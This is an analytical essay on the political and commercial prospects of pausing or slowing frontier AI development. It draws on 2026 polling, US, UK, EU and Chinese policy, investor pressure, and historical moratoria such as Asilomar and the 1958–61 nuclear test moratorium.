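In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a way for companies to pause without losing their staff. A leading company would announce that it had stopped frontier training, and perhaps smaller capability experiments, and move people to alignment and products. It would define the pause to suit its own organisation and resume training if nobody followed. Resuming would limit how far a rival could get ahead, which is the main danger of a long pause by one company.

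### Would company heads want a pause that everyone joined?

At its March 2026 protest, the group StopTheRace.ai also asked companies to commit to a pause that would begin only if all the others joined. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle, so the protesters did not target his company. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new scaling policy did not include a commitment. Scott Alexander called the demand reasonable but thought such a pause so unlikely that protests would mainly raise awareness.

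thezvi asks for less than a commitment when he presses Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everybody, a request he credits to Alexander. If the answer is yes, the obstacle is coordination, and advocates should concentrate on inspection and diplomacy. If it is no, company heads might oppose a treaty even if China offered to sign it.

Amodei's November essay suggests that he would oppose even a universal pause. Of his three reasons against a pause, only the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first disappears if everyone stops. The benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely would remain. thezvi therefore presumes that this is Amodei's position and wants him to say so.

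The post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* is more hopeful. It notes that Elon Musk and Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei has said he wishes there were more time. It argues that all three should therefore sign the 2025 statement, and that their employees should press them to. But someone can want more time and still oppose a ban that lasts until scientists and the public agree to lift it.

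A company could also say yes while planning to use its rivals' restraint to pull ahead, so the answer alone wouldn't reveal which companies would really stop. A yes would still make a later refusal more embarrassing. A binding promise would mean more, but Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to make one than to decide to pause now. To keep the promise, they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether everyone else had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

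## Political prospects of a deliberate slowdown

A law binds every AI developer in a country at once, so company heads would not have to judge whether their rivals had really stopped. In the United States, such a law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers if he vetoes it. A president could also use powers he already has, or make an agreement with China, which would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate if it took the form of a treaty. Donald Trump opposes a slowdown and his term runs until January 2029, so a government-imposed slowdown before then would require him to change his mind or Congress to override him.

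### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but support for action depends on the question asked. The AP-NORC Center asked only about the pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Public First, polling for Politico, asked people in the US, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain to choose between a pause and further development. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) describes a third poll, in which some people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

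| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, in outline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| Public First | 13–15 September | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | Is AI good enough now, so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue for significant benefits? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue, depending on the country |
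| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |

People can say AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. Support falls to about half when the question mentions benefits they would lose, and almost disappears when the option is to stop AI altogether. Some of the last drop may come from what people think stopping AI would involve. 80,000 Hours says many people picture ChatGPT being shut down, although companies could stop building stronger models and leave existing ones running. Public First's wording, which treats today's AI as good enough, makes that distinction easier to understand. The polls also differ in method, so wording can't explain the whole gap. All three took place within about two weeks of Amodei's first essay on pacing, when the subject was in the news every day, so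 support may not last.

Answers to questions about China depend just as much on wording. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, fewer than half called competing with China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said so about keeping AI under human control. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that in several of the six countries Public First polled, most people would accept falling behind others if it meant safer development.

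Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40% in the Public First poll, yet almost half said the US should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks. The poll probably included 700 or 800 of these voters, and in a group that size a gap smaller than about 7 points could easily be chance. The poll therefore shows that Trump's voters are divided but not which side is larger.

Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. These figures don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

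Opposition to data centres may have more effect. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, according to an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Local councils could slow the growth of compute by refusing permits, even without a federal decision to slow AI. But a refusal would affect hospitals that want to run existing models as well as companies that want to train new ones, and passing a safety test would not reverse it.

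### Washington

Trump called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to his view that AI is a contest with China, which the United States will win with minimal regulation. Reports differ on how much regulation he ruled out at the Asia-Pacific summit in November. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would leave room for American rules. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Business Standard) gives the word as "robust" instead of "globalist", which would leave room for almost no rules.

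His administration has nevertheless held models back. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use finished models and did not restrict training, but they required no new law. A president who wanted a slowdown could start with the same powers, though courts might not let him use export law to limit domestic training.

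The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, though Trump calls it morally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it in September and promised internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. On 3 December they met officials to set dates for these commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Its board committee "will aim" to meet by 31 January too.

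Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, which makes the accord more useful than most company promises. But none of these milestones limits training or lets an auditor stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and legislators made it binding only later. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is unlikely to push to make the accord binding. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that America stays ahead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

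Among the federal proposals, the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence is far stricter than the industry's October draft. Amodei's outline, which he published as an essay rather than a bill, falls between the two. In September, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

The July break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs were serious, but they led to promises and a voluntary accord rather than a law. Passing a law would probably take an incident that hurt far more people. The alternative is to wait for another president. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will be about 75 times longer by January 2029, when the next presidential term begins.

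### London, Brussels and Beijing

British policy changed quickly in 2026. Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. He also said that AI had helped attackers force the work and pensions ministry's services offline the week before, although investigators had not established who was responsible.

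Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists four safeguards:

- people stay in control of AI systems and can intervene;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
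- the public shares in the benefits.

None of them limits how fast companies may develop AI. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles for each country to put into practice, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports. That approach worked because the main financial powers took part. The US skipped the G20's 2025 summit in Johannesburg and did not join its declaration, which covered AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. A compact without the US would not cover most frontier companies. Washington made AI a focus of its own G20 summit in 2026, so it may still negotiate. Burnham admits the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act.

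Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invited the leading AI companies in September to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace development. But Digi24 notes that Europe has almost no frontier developers, that France's Mistral is its strongest competitor, and that the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up. The EU could bar unsafe models from its market. American companies would then lose customers but could still train models.

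China has its own AI rules and is discussing AI safety with the US, but it has not offered to slow down. Since it is behind, it has little reason to slow down first.

### Who would lose from a slowdown

AI companies have already promised to pay for much of the computing power they expect to use. Anthropic's agreements are worth up to $517 billion. If it spread the payments evenly over five years, it would owe about $103 billion a year, and the $81 billion it raised on the stock market in November would cover a little over nine months. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have valued AI companies on the expectation that they will move fast, and so will not let them slow down.

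But the cost of a rule depends on what it stops. A company that can't train a new model can still rent out its chips or use them to serve customers. A waiting period like Amodei's would therefore meet less resistance from investors than a rule that required companies to switch off their chips.

Anthropic's listing also gives people with savings in index funds a stake in its growth, and politicians may hesitate to pass a law that lowers the value of pensions. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit, so shareholders would find it harder to challenge a pause in court.

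Governments have their own stake in AI development because they depend on AI companies for some of their operations and, in some cases, for investment and tax revenue. Jensen Huang, one of the most influential opponents of a slowdown, is no longer Nvidia's chief executive, but that may not help those who support one. According to Business Standard, an alleged espionage scandal involving him and Nvidia has strengthened the members of Congress who want tighter export controls, and many of them want to beat China rather than agree on limits with it.

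### Three earlier moratoria

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories, but scientists generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 for the laboratories it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

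In both the 1974 letter and the appeals of 2026, the people doing the work asked for restraint. But Berg's colleagues had little to sell. Genentech, the first big company to use the method, was founded in 1976, after the pause had ended. Most of the researchers also relied on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules that followed. Frontier AI companies have private money, products and rivals, and Altman and Amodei did not stop their companies' training when they called for slower progress.

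The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 that rested only on their own declarations. They could not agree on inspections, so each relied on its own seismic stations and air samples to detect violations. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so the next day. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

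The nuclear testing moratorium stopped explosions but not weapons design, so the Soviet Union could prepare a long series of tests in secret. An AI pause might produce a similar overhang if research continued. Training runs would be harder to detect than atmospheric nuclear tests, which spread fallout that other countries can measure.

In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the three powers went on to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to verify. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. He argues that strong fear of this kind led governments to accept inspections under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty that they might otherwise have found too intrusive. If he is right, leaders may need a near-disaster before they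 accept the inspections an AI treaty requires.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. Officials enforced the pause through grants, and it did not bind laboratories abroad. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten continue. In December 2017 the government replaced it with a special review of risky proposals.

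During the earlier pause on funding for gain-of-function research, officials had to decide which experiments counted as dangerous, much as AI regulators would have to decide which models count as significantly more capable. Officials could stop that research by withholding money, but AI companies don't need federal grants. In May 2025, Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. He evidently doesn't object to every pause in research, but this one didn't deprive any large company of its products and, in his view, gave China no advantage.

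### How likely informed people think a slowdown is

There are few useful forecasts of a deliberate slowdown. Forecasting platforms and expert panels have published many estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, but there is no well-established forecast of a government-imposed pause or treaty that clearly defines what would count as one. Informed opinions are mostly given without probabilities. Garekar thought that both global cooperation and major safety legislation were unlikely before a major incident. In September, Amodei, who wants a global agreement, called its more ambitious forms unlikely. Scott Alexander is similarly doubtful about a global pause.

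Any forecast depends heavily on how it defines a slowdown. In the summer of 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of a finished model, and in August OpenAI chose to stop a large training run for safety reasons. Either could count as a slowdown. A law that limits training, or that delays the use of a new model to build the next one, is much less likely soon, because it would need Trump's support or two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. A joint limit with China would also need China's agreement and a way to verify that both countries comply. Two people who put the chance of a pause by 2028 at 90% and 5% may therefore disagree only about what counts as a pause.
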